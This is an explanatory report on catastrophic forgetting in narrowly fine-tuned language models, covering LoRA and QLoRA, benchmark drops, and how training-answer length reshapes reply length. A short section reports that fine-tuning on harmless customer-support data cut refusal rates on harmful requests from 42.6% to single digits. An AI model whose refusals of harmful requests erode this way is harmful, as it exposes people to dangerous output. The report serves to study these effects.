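# Catastrophic forgetting when a 7-billion-parameter language model is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset, and its effect on the text it generates

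## What is narrow fine-tuning, and what can a model forget?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually on far less data than its first training used. In narrow fine-tuning, the new data comes from a single domain or task, such as a few thousand medical questions with their answers or news articles with their headlines. People fine-tune open language models, whose weights anyone can download, this way because it is an inexpensive way to get a model that does one job well. The model often then does worse at other jobs. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and they had studied it in small neural networks for decades before large language models existed.

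Models used for this work often have about 7 billion parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that store everything the model has learned. A model of that size can hold a decent conversation and still run on one good graphics card.

### From raw text to a chat model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

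In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model continues documents, so it may not answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the base model on a wide mix of prompts paired with good answers, until it replies that the capital is Paris. Further stages usually follow. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million prompts with answers, then about a million pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning on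 some 10,000 prompts.

Someone who downloads the finished chat model and trains it on their own data adds another stage to this sequence, usually with a much smaller and more uniform dataset. The initial model is the model just before this last stage, and forgetting is measured relative to it.

The text a chat model receives has to show who is speaking, so developers wrap each conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout of special tokens that users normally never see. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "Paris." In the common layout that Lambert describes, the sequence starts with a marker that opens a turn, followed by the word "user", a line break, the question, and a marker that closes the turn. The opening marker then appears again, followed by the word "assistant", and the model generates "Paris", a full stop and the closing marker. The closing marker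 is also the end token, so the program stops generating when the model emits it.

Template tokens differ between model families. The template of Zephyr, an open chat model, ends every turn with a general end-of-sequence token, while Tülu's puts an end-of-text token only after the assistant's turn. Someone who fine-tunes a model on their own data can easily use a different layout from the one its developers used.

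### The loss and the training run

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on pairs of prompts and correct answers. Training software scores the model with a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

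that is, the mean of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. The prompt tokens serve as context and add nothing to the sum. Lambert calls this prompt masking; its purpose is to train the model on replies and leave out the prediction of what users will ask.

The answer "Paris." from above has three tokens, including the end token, which is normally counted. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the full stop 0.8 and the end token 0.9, the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105. The loss is their average, 0.34. If training raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.18. It reaches zero only when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1.

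In this formula, the preceding tokens $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$ always come from the reference answer, even where the model would have written something else, so the model is not trained to continue from its own mistakes. The probabilities of all next tokens must also add up to 1, so raising one lowers the total for the others. For example, training on a thousand examples that end after ten words raises the probability of the end token at that point, which lowers the probability of continuing.

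To reduce the loss, the software computes its gradient $g$, which gives the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

One such update is called a step, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far it moves the weights. The software computes each gradient from a batch, which is a small group of examples, and a full pass through the dataset is an epoch. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 8, an epoch takes 125 steps. In practice, an optimizer such as Adam adjusts the size of the move for each weight separately, using running averages of that weight's gradient and of the gradient's square.

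Learning rates in supervised fine-tuning are typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. Lambert cites OLMo 2, an open model family whose developers pretrained with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and fine-tuned with 1 × 10⁻⁵. Changing the weights cautiously makes sense because they are already good and the fine-tuning dataset and batches are small.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

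Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, and its main drawback is the memory it needs. For each weight, the graphics card has to hold the weight itself, its gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model of 65 billion weights needs more than 780 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per weight. At that rate a model of 7 billion weights needs about 84 gigabytes, while a high-end consumer card has 24 or 32.

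Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets around this by training far fewer numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the guess that the change a new task requires in a weight matrix is simple, in the sense that a matrix of low rank can express it. They freeze the original matrix $W_0$ and write the new one as

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is a small number that the user picks. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8. The two small matrices together then have 65,536 entries, 1/256 of the nearly 16.8 million in the original.

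Hu and colleagues initialize $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and training starts from the initial model. They also multiply $BA$ by a constant $\alpha/r$, which works much like a second learning rate. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. The memory saving comes mostly from the optimizer, which no longer keeps averages for the frozen weights.

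QLoRA also shrinks the frozen weights, storing each in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Four bits allow only 16 different values. Pretrained weights tend to follow a bell curve, so Dettmers and colleagues space these values to make each represent about the same number of weights. To use a weight matrix, the software expands it to 16 bits, multiplies it by the input, and adds the contribution of the adapter, the small trained matrices. The gradient passes back through the frozen weights but changes only the adapter, which stays at 16 bits.

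People with a single graphics card use LoRA or QLoRA on 7-billion-parameter models because these methods need less memory. At 16 bits the frozen weights take about 14 gigabytes, so LoRA fits on a 24-gigabyte card with some room for the rest of the computation. With QLoRA, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta's open LLaMA family take about 5 gigabytes and the adapter takes 26 megabytes. Using less memory need not make the model much worse at the new task. On LLaMA 7B, Dettmers and colleagues matched full fine-tuning once they put adapters on all the linear layers of the network's blocks, and the choice of rank hardly mattered.

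Even a small adapter can alter every entry of $W_0$, because the product $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W_0$ and is added to it. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model using an adapter with 0.22% as many weights as the model. The model's average score on general tests fell by about a quarter, which they present as evidence against the common belief that adapters are safe.

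### What makes a dataset narrow

A dataset is narrow when its prompt-and-answer pairs resemble each other in subject, format and length. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models on one narrow task at a time. One task was writing headlines for articles, and another was explaining why two sentences are unrelated. The answers are a line or a sentence long, and all the prompts open with the same boilerplate about an instruction that describes a task.

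A dataset can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. News headlines cover politics, sport and business, so the headline set is fairly broad in subject, but its format hardly varies. A set of medical questions with answers of all lengths is narrow in subject but more varied in format.

A dataset's narrowness is separate from its size. Luo and colleagues used 100,000 training samples, but each task was still narrow. Dettmers and colleagues got better chat models from about 9,000 samples of OASST1, a collection of crowd-written conversations with an assistant, than from 450,000 samples of FLAN v2, a large compilation of academic language tasks.

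### Catastrophic forgetting and its cause

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, under the name catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their best-known experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and after 15 it was zero. The network even got worse at first on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets. Roger Ratcliff reported similar results in 1990.

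People forget too, but usually gradually. In the experiments that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, volunteers who learned a second list of word pairs lost the first list bit by bit, while a network that learned the lists one after the other lost the first almost entirely. When McCloskey and Cohen trained on both lists together, the network learned both, so it had enough capacity and the forgetting came from the order of training. The networks of the time were small, but the problem remains in deep networks, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes as almost completely unable to learn continually in the way people do.

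French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the same property that makes neural networks useful, storing everything in one shared set of weights. Sharing weights lets a network apply what it learned from one example to similar ones, but it also means that changing the weights to fit new examples alters the network's response to old ones.

The loss formula shows why nothing corrects the damage. It contains the new pairs and nothing else. Call the loss on the old material $L_{\text{old}}$ and its gradient $g_{\text{old}}$. For a small step along the gradient of the new data,

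$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the step also improves the model on the old material, but if they point in opposing directions, the step makes it worse. An ordinary fine-tuning run never computes $g_{\text{old}}$, so it cannot distinguish these cases. When a step on headline data happens to make the model worse at arithmetic, the training loss does not reflect the change, and nothing in the training directs later steps to undo it. Long runs add a further problem, because the initial model has already been trained thoroughly on the old material. Its weights should therefore lie near a low point of $L_{\text{old}}$, where almost every long move increases that loss. Riemer and colleagues explain the cause similarly.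 They say that the new and old data follow different distributions, and that the more consecutive steps a model takes on the new data, the less likely those steps are to help with the old data too.

Luo and colleagues found catastrophic forgetting in language models with 1 to 7 billion weights, although earlier work suggested that pretraining might prevent it. French reports that Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington eliminated interference by first training a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. New items then looked much like old ones and required little change to the weights. Language is also regular, and large language models have had at least as much pretraining as any other network. They probably still forget because a narrow dataset is very different from a random sample of language. Each pair may look familiar on its own, but thousands of near-identical pairs push the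 weights the same way at every step.

A model has to change to learn a new task, but those changes can also make it forget. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma, where plasticity is the capacity to learn new things and stability is the capacity to keep old ones. In a fine-tuning run, acquisition is the gain on the new task and forgetting is the drop on general tasks, both measured relative to the initial model. How much forgetting is acceptable depends on what the model will be used for. Riemer and colleagues observe that losing an ability doesn't matter if nobody will need it, but that the fine-tuner rarely knows this in advance. A model fine-tuned to write headlines may never have to do arithmetic, but it does have to follow instructions and stop when the headline is finished, and those abilities are stored in the same weights.

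## How much general ability is lost, and which tests show it?

Riemer and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, including the 7-billion-parameter model that lost about a quarter of its general score. They trained the models on five separate tasks, with 1,000 examples each: rewriting text in simpler words, replying to someone in a given emotional state, writing the question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. They used LoRA with a rank of 32, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 8, and averaged every result over seven random seeds.

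Before and after training they ran six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

- HellaSwag: choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage.
- WinoGrande: choose the word that fits a gap in a sentence, which takes some common sense.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects.
- TruthfulQA: answer questions that tempt people into common false beliefs.
- HumanEval: write short programs, which the test software then runs.
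- IFEval: follow instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case.

The table gives the average of the six scores. The last column gives the improvement on the new task in BERTScore, which measures how close in meaning the model's answers are to the reference answers.

| Parameters | Score before | Score after | Points lost | Share of score lost | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
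| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 19.2% | 2.3 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 24.7% | 2.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 25.9% | 2.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 30.6% | 2.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell 17.1 points from 66.22, to about what the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored before any fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter model ended slightly below that level. Larger models lost more points and a larger share of their original scores.

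### Generated tests and likelihood-scored tests

An average over six tests doesn't show which abilities suffered. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) directly compares two kinds of test. On a generated test, the model writes an answer and a program checks the text. On a likelihood-scored test, the model writes nothing, and software compares the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answer options.

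The experiment used three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Each model learned facts from energy and engineering documents in one run and from biomedical articles in another, giving six settings. The biomedical articles appeared online between May and August 2026, after all three models were released, so most of the facts should have been new to the models. Each domain had 9,600 question-answer pairs. Training made one pass through the data, in 300 steps of 32 pairs, and updated all the weights at a constant, cautious learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

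The tests of general ability used fixed subsets of five benchmarks to save time. The three not yet described in this report are MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly reasoning tasks; and HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with more checks on each program.

| Test | Questions | How the software scores it | Average change (points) | Range over the six settings |
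|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 120 | generated | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 270 | generated | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 64 | generated | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 |
| MATH-500 | 100 | generated | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 |
| MMLU | 285 | likelihood | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 |

Scores on the four tests that require the model to generate text fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU scores fell by 0.4. The contrast was sharpest for SmolLM3 after biomedical training. Its IFEval score dropped from 71% to 9%, and it went from solving about half of the 64 programming problems to solving none. Its MMLU score fell only from 59.3% to 58.2%, so checking MMLU alone would not have revealed the loss.

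The samples are small, so one programming problem is worth 1.6 points and a score from 285 questions is uncertain by two or three points. The six settings also reuse the same questions, so their results aren't independent. The changes on MMLU could be due to chance, but the average losses on the generated tests are far too large for that.

The scoring procedure explains much of the difference. For MMLU, Shi and colleagues put five worked examples into the prompt, then the question with its four options, and then the opening of the answer, up to the point where the letter belongs. The software reads the model's probabilities at that point and picks the likeliest option:

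$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p_\theta(a \mid x)$$

where $x$ is all the text so far. Suppose B is correct, and the initial model gives it a probability of 0.90 and C a probability of 0.05. After fine-tuning on answers in full sentences, the model might give 0.70 to words that begin a sentence, 0.20 to B and 0.08 to C. B is still the likeliest of the four options, so the model still scores the point. Left to write its own answer, though, it would usually not write a letter at all.

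A model makes hundreds of such choices in a row to generate an answer. The initial models' solutions to MATH-500 problems had a median length of 242 words, and over that length a model has to keep its reasoning in order, follow the requested format and stop in the right place. If each word had an independent 1% chance of sending the solution permanently off course, only about one in eleven 242-word solutions would avoid such an error. Real errors are not independent, and models can recover from some of them, but errors cannot build up in a likelihood-scored test with one-letter options because only a single position is scored.

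The results on BIG-Bench Hard show what broken generation does to a score. The model reasons step by step, and then a program searches the text for the final answer and compares it with the correct one. If the program can't find an answer, the model gets no credit. Over the six settings there were 1,620 answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial models | 1,154 | 370 | 96 (6%) |
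| After fine-tuning | 571 | 328 | 721 (45%) |

The prompt included three worked examples in the expected layout, but the fine-tuned models still failed to follow it almost half the time. They also gave fewer wrong answers than before, so the number of unreadable answers rose by more than the number of right answers fell. The reasoning probably got worse too, since right answers fell from 76% to 64% of the readable ones.

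A test that scores generated text can overstate how much a model has forgotten, because an unreadable answer scores zero even if its reasoning is sound. A likelihood-scored test can understate the loss. The first kind of test is more relevant to users, because they read what the model writes.

### Multiple-choice scores can fall too

MMLU doesn't always hold up. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, and in their hands it lost 19.6 points on MMLU. They trained it and Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on three datasets: facts about invented authors, chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician. The changes after ordinary full fine-tuning, in points, were:

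| Training data | Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Qwen3-4B, IFEval | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | −19.6 | −9.4 | −3.6 | −21.7 |
| Chemistry | −17.3 | −17.6 | −5.2 | −23.3 |
| Galician | −10.4 | −25.1 | −4.2 | −16.7 |

Llama-3-8B roughly follows the pattern that Shi and colleagues found, with a small loss on MMLU and a large one on IFEval. But Qwen3-4B lost twice as much on MMLU as on IFEval after training on data about invented authors. Scores on HellaSwag, which is multiple-choice like MMLU, fell by 7 to 12 points in all six cases.

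The appendices of the two papers describe different training. Shi and colleagues went through their data once at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Prashant and colleagues trained on 3,600 pairs about the invented authors for up to five epochs, in batches of 16 or 32, which allows up to 1,125 steps. They tried learning rates as high as 10⁻⁴ and kept the version of the model that did best on the new task, regardless of its general abilities. Choosing a model this way tends to favour heavy training. Prashant and colleagues also describe MMLU as a multiple-choice test but don't state whether they scored it by likelihood. If the model had to write the answer letter, formatting errors would also have lowered its score.

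Heavier training is probably the main reason for the difference. When Prashant and colleagues chose a lower learning rate, Qwen3-4B lost only 3.2 points on MMLU, although it also learned much less about the authors. The scoring method may still contribute, because a lower rate should also do less damage to the format of the answers. But large losses can also occur under likelihood scoring. In one variant of their experiment, Shi and colleagues mixed general instructions with another dataset's answers into the training, and SmolLM3 lost 18.2 points on likelihood-scored MMLU. They traced part of the change in its behaviour to formatting habits in those answers, but couldn't fully explain the loss. The loss also depends on the model. Llama-3-8B lost little on MMLU under the same procedure that lowered Qwen3-4B's score by up to 19.6 points.

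Riemer and colleagues found an average loss of 17.1 points over six benchmarks, which probably includes losses on multiple-choice tests as well. The six losses add up to about 103 points, so if scores had fallen only on IFEval and HumanEval, each would have lost about 51 points. Shi and colleagues saw losses that large on similar tests, but only in their worst settings.

IFEval is a more dependable sign of damage than MMLU. IFEval scores fell by at least 9.4 points in all twelve settings of these two studies, whereas the drop in MMLU ranged from zero to almost 20 points. A drop in a likelihood-scored test is good evidence of damage, but a stable score is only weak evidence that the model can still write a usable answer.

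### Early results on models from 2023

In 2023, Luo and colleagues found heavy losses using only tests with fixed answer options. They trained each model on five tasks one after another, so the damage could accumulate, and they trained for much longer than the newer studies did. Three epochs over 100,000 samples in batches of 32 come to more than 9,000 steps, at least thirty times the 300 that Shi and colleagues used.

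LLaMA-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU during fine-tuning. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options. Its average on six reasoning tests fell from 58.7% to 40.4%, and its reading comprehension score fell from 41.4% to 27.6%. Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B after general instruction tuning on 52,000 examples, lost less, falling from 39.3% to 29.9% on MMLU.

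They also reported that larger models forget more, based on versions of BLOOMZ, a multilingual instruction-tuned model, with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters. On MMLU, this is partly because a model that starts further above the guessing level can lose more before reaching it. The four sizes started between 27.2% and 33.1% and all finished between 23.8% and 25.6%, close to guessing. On the reasoning tests, where scores had more room to fall, the largest BLOOMZ lost the most but still finished ahead of the smallest, at 49.2% against 42.0%. The results of Riemer and colleagues are less favorable to large models, because their 14-billion-parameter model finished below the 7-billion-parameter one.

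Care is needed in comparing the size of these losses across studies. Luo and colleagues summarised forgetting as a percentage of the initial score, averaged over the results after each of the five tasks. For a set of tests $E$ and $N$ training tasks,

$$FG = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0^e - R_m^e}{R_0^e}\times 100\%$$

where $R_0^e$ is the initial model's score on test $e$ and $R_m^e$ its score after $m$ training tasks. On MMLU this gives 18.4% for the largest BLOOMZ. By the end of the fifth task it had in fact lost about 23% of its score, but the average includes the earlier stages, when the damage was smaller. Neither figure is comparable with a loss of 17.1 points, which for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 25.9% of the initial score.

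### Weighing what the model learns against what it forgets

Because of the stability–plasticity dilemma, a useful comparison of fine-tuning methods has to include both acquisition and forgetting. Shi and colleagues measured acquisition with 512 questions about the facts they had taught, worded differently from the training questions. Three other language models acted as judges. An answer counted as right if at least two of them found that it contained all the core facts. If the initial model gets $C^0$ answers right and the fine-tuned model gets $C$, acquisition is

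$$A = 100\,\frac{C - C^0}{512}$$

Forgetting is the average decline over the five general tests,

$$F = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\max(0,\; G_k^0 - G_k)$$

where $G_k^0$ and $G_k$ are the scores on test $k$ before and after fine-tuning. A test on which the model improved counts as zero, so a gain on one test can't hide a loss on another. The combined score is $S = A - F$, and the initial model has a score of zero by definition.

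SmolLM3 answered 83 of the biomedical questions correctly before training and 190 afterwards, so its acquisition, $A$, is 20.9 points. Its scores on the five tests fell by 61.7, 1.1, 45.0, 55.6 and 51.6 points, an average of 43.0. Subtracting this average from $A$ gives an $S$ of −22.1. Over the six settings, acquisition averaged 15.2 points and forgetting 28.1. $S$ was negative in every setting, so by this measure ordinary fine-tuning always left the model worse off.

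That verdict depends on the mix of tests and on giving lost and gained points equal weight. The model generates its answers in four of the five tests. With four tests like MMLU and one generated test, average forgetting for the same models would have been about 7 points. The more general score $S_\beta = A - \beta F$ lets the user choose the weight $\beta$ of a lost point relative to a gained one. For SmolLM3 on the biomedical data, the score is zero at a $\beta$ of about 0.49, so fine-tuning is worthwhile only for someone who gives a lost point less than about half the weight of a gained one.

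$S$ is also hard to compare between studies because they measure acquisition in different units. In the engineering domain, Shi and colleagues had no usable list of facts for 138 of the 512 questions and never counted answers to them as right, which lowers $A$. Riemer and colleagues measured acquisition with BERTScore, on which the initial models already scored about 81. BERTScores tend to bunch together, so the gain of 2.6 points for their 7-billion-parameter model may be a bigger improvement than it looks, and subtracting 17.1 points of forgetting from it would give a number without much meaning. Within one study, the units stay the same, so $S$ is a fair way to rank methods as long as $A$ and $F$ appear beside it.

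### Weakened refusals

General benchmarks mostly measure ability, but fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to requests it should refuse. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 message pairs from booking customer support. Although the domain was harmless, the average rate of clear refusals on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 42.6% to single digits.

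## Why do answers become shorter or longer?

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset usually makes a model's replies shorter or longer, moving them toward the length of the training answers, even for prompts unrelated to the dataset. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the models that lost 35 points on generated tests also gave typical replies at most half as long as before, and about a tenth as long on IFEval.

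### How a model learns when to stop

Since the loss normally counts the end token, each training answer also teaches the model where to stop.

At each position in an answer, the model computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for every token $k$ on its list, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. The loss at that position changes with each score as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

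Here $q_k$ is the target probability, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning sets to 1 for the next token in the training answer and to 0 for all others (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*). Training lowers a token's score where the difference is positive and raises it where the difference is negative.

Suppose a training answer is one sentence long, and the initial model gives the end token a probability of 0.1 after that sentence because it would usually go on to explain. The difference between this probability and its target is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so training pushes the model strongly towards stopping there. If the training answer instead runs to several paragraphs, and the initial model gives the end token a probability of 0.7 after the first one, the difference is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, so training pushes the model towards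 continuing.

Xie and colleagues object to training targets that treat the token in the dataset as the only correct one, because other tokens are usually valid too. This is especially true of the end token, since most questions can be answered well in either a sentence or a page, but fine-tuning treats only the answer in the dataset as correct.

Small changes in the probability of stopping can greatly change the length of an answer. A model that stops with a probability of 0.1 after each sentence writes ten sentences on average. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 0.5, the average falls to two. The effect can be even sharper under greedy decoding, which Shi and colleagues used in their tests, because the program always picks the most likely token. The answer then ends as soon as the end token is more likely than any other. Raising the end token's probability after the first sentence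 from 0.4 to 0.6 can be enough to shorten a page-long answer to one sentence.

The habit of stopping early spreads to other prompts because nothing in a narrow dataset limits it to the domain. Every training example has the same template token before the answer, and the same weights produce every reply. Stopping early in all replies lowers the training loss as much as stopping early only in replies about biomedicine, and the dataset has no long answers to other kinds of question that would teach the model the difference.

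### Short training answers

Shi and colleagues used training answers that averaged about 30 tokens, while the initial models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The training consisted entirely of factual questions about documents, but replies also became shorter on instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and programming. The table gives median lengths in words, averaged over the six combinations of model and domain.

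| Test | Initial models | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ | 46 | 23 |

One IFEval prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in lower case, urging them to vote. Before fine-tuning, SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter that followed the instruction. After fine-tuning on biomedical facts, its whole reply was "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The reply is on topic, but it isn't a letter, and its capital P breaks the one rule the test checks.

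Two other results fit the idea that the training answers set the length of a model's replies. First, the biomedical answers were shorter than the engineering ones (about 22 tokens against 37), and training on them caused more forgetting, averaging 33.2 points against 23.0. This is weak evidence, because the domains differ in other ways and Qwen3-4B lost about 20 points in both. Second, Shi and colleagues had each initial model rewrite the training answers in its own words, which kept the facts but lengthened the answers to an average of 40 to 142 tokens, depending on the model and domain. After training on these, the models' median IFEval replies were 53% of their original length, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning. The rewriting also changed the style of the answers, so length may not explain the whole difference.

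Models whose replies shortened more also tended to lose more accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained 60 models, with ten training methods in each of the six settings, and compared each model's change in median reply length with its change in accuracy. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.84 on BIG-Bench Hard, 0.81 on MATH-500 and 0.77 on IFEval. The 60 results aren't independent of each other, but the pattern is strong on all three tests.

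They also looked at individual questions that the initial model had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage that the fine-tuned models got wrong, grouped by the length of the new reply relative to the initial model's.

| Length of new reply | IFEval | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% of the original | 70 | 84 | 83 |
| 25–50% | 46 | 60 | 58 |
| 50–80% | 29 | 34 | 35 |
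| 80–125% | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| Over 125% | 49 | 37 | 46 |

Replies failed least often when they stayed within about 25% of their original length. Much longer replies failed often, and some of these may have continued until the test software cut them off at a fixed limit.

A change in reply length is therefore a useful early warning. Comparing the median length of replies to a few dozen general prompts before and after fine-tuning takes minutes and needs no grading. Likelihood-scored MMLU can't detect this change because the model doesn't generate replies.

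### Long training answers

Long training answers have the opposite effect. In *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, Do, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B to answer questions about long collections of documents. The 922 training answers were reasoning traces, which are step-by-step accounts of how to find the answer, and their median length was 1,480 tokens. The researchers used LoRA with a rank of 8 and trained for 200 steps, about one pass through the data.

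After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B both wrote longer outputs across five benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-20B, the increase was largest at the low reasoning setting, which normally keeps its thinking brief. The distribution of Qwen3-4B's output lengths became similar to that of the 35-billion-parameter model that had written its training traces.

In this case, average accuracy rose along with length, by 6.25 points for GPT-OSS-20B at the low setting and by 3.37 points for Qwen3-4B. However, all five benchmarks test reasoning over long texts, so the gains don't rule out losses on other tasks, and Do and colleagues describe some of the longer outputs as overthinking.

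They also trained GPT-OSS-20B on the same questions with only the short final answers, leaving out the traces and the documents. They expected this to add knowledge without changing how the model reasoned, but average accuracy fell from 36.9% to 30.2%. A model that has learned to reply with only a short answer may well skip the search through the documents that these benchmarks require. The missing documents could also explain part of the drop, because the model practised answering without reading any.

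Fine-tuned models can also write answers far longer than those they were trained on. When Do and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten times their usual rate, their models wrote so much that requests timed out and the researchers couldn't measure accuracy reliably. More training had a similar effect on GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting. With a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the model was usable after 200 steps but took too long to test after 500 or 1,000.

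The way the loss treats the end token may help explain this. In a 1,480-token answer, the end token is the target once and the wrong choice 1,479 times. Because the loss averages over the tokens of an answer, that one example of stopping also has far less weight than it would in a 30-token answer. Answers can't shrink below one token, but they have no natural upper limit. If a model's chance of stopping after each sentence falls from 0.1 to 0.01, its answers grow from ten sentences to a hundred on average. Do and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that the high learning rate moved the weights too far from the initial model. Both explanations could be true.

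Longer answers can also be less accurate. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, studied base models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, after training on general or medical instructions. They use the term "style imitation" for the copying of broad traits such as length and structure. In several of their examples, a model began with a correct answer and then added false details. They suspect the model had learned to give long, detailed answers and invented material when it ran out of knowledge. To check, they trained another model on the same dataset with simplified answers. Its replies were shorter and less likely to contain invented details.

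These are examples rather than measurements, and they come from turning a base model into a chat model, so there was no earlier chat style to lose. They still show a problem that average length can't reveal. An eight-word reply to a request for a letter is obviously wrong, but a longer reply that ends with two invented sentences may look better than the original.

### Is length only a symptom?

Length and accuracy could fall together because both decline as fine-tuning moves the model further from its initial state. A training method that changes the model less would then preserve both, even if length had no influence on accuracy.

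Short replies don't seem to be the only reason the model failed more IFEval instructions. If they were the main reason, the pass rate should have fallen most for instructions about length, but it fell only from 59% to 48%. It fell from 90% to 35% for instructions about format, such as using sections or lists, and from 90% to 13% for instructions to begin or end with a particular phrase.

Brevity can explain some of the failures to follow format instructions, because a one-sentence reply has no room for three sections. But a short reply can still begin with a required phrase, and SmolLM3 could have written its eight words about voting in lower case. The models had probably learned to answer every prompt directly, as in the training data, and to ignore its other instructions.

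Shi and colleagues also found that accuracy can fall even when length doesn't change. When they mixed general instructions, with answers from another dataset, into the training, solutions to MATH-500 problems kept the initial models' median length, but the score fell by 4.3 points on average. When they used the initial models' own answers to the same instructions, a method they call InstructReplay, solutions were about 12% shorter than the initial models' and the score fell by only 0.2 points. The test had 100 problems, so 4.3 points is about four problems per model, but the score fell in five of the six settings, by two to nine points.

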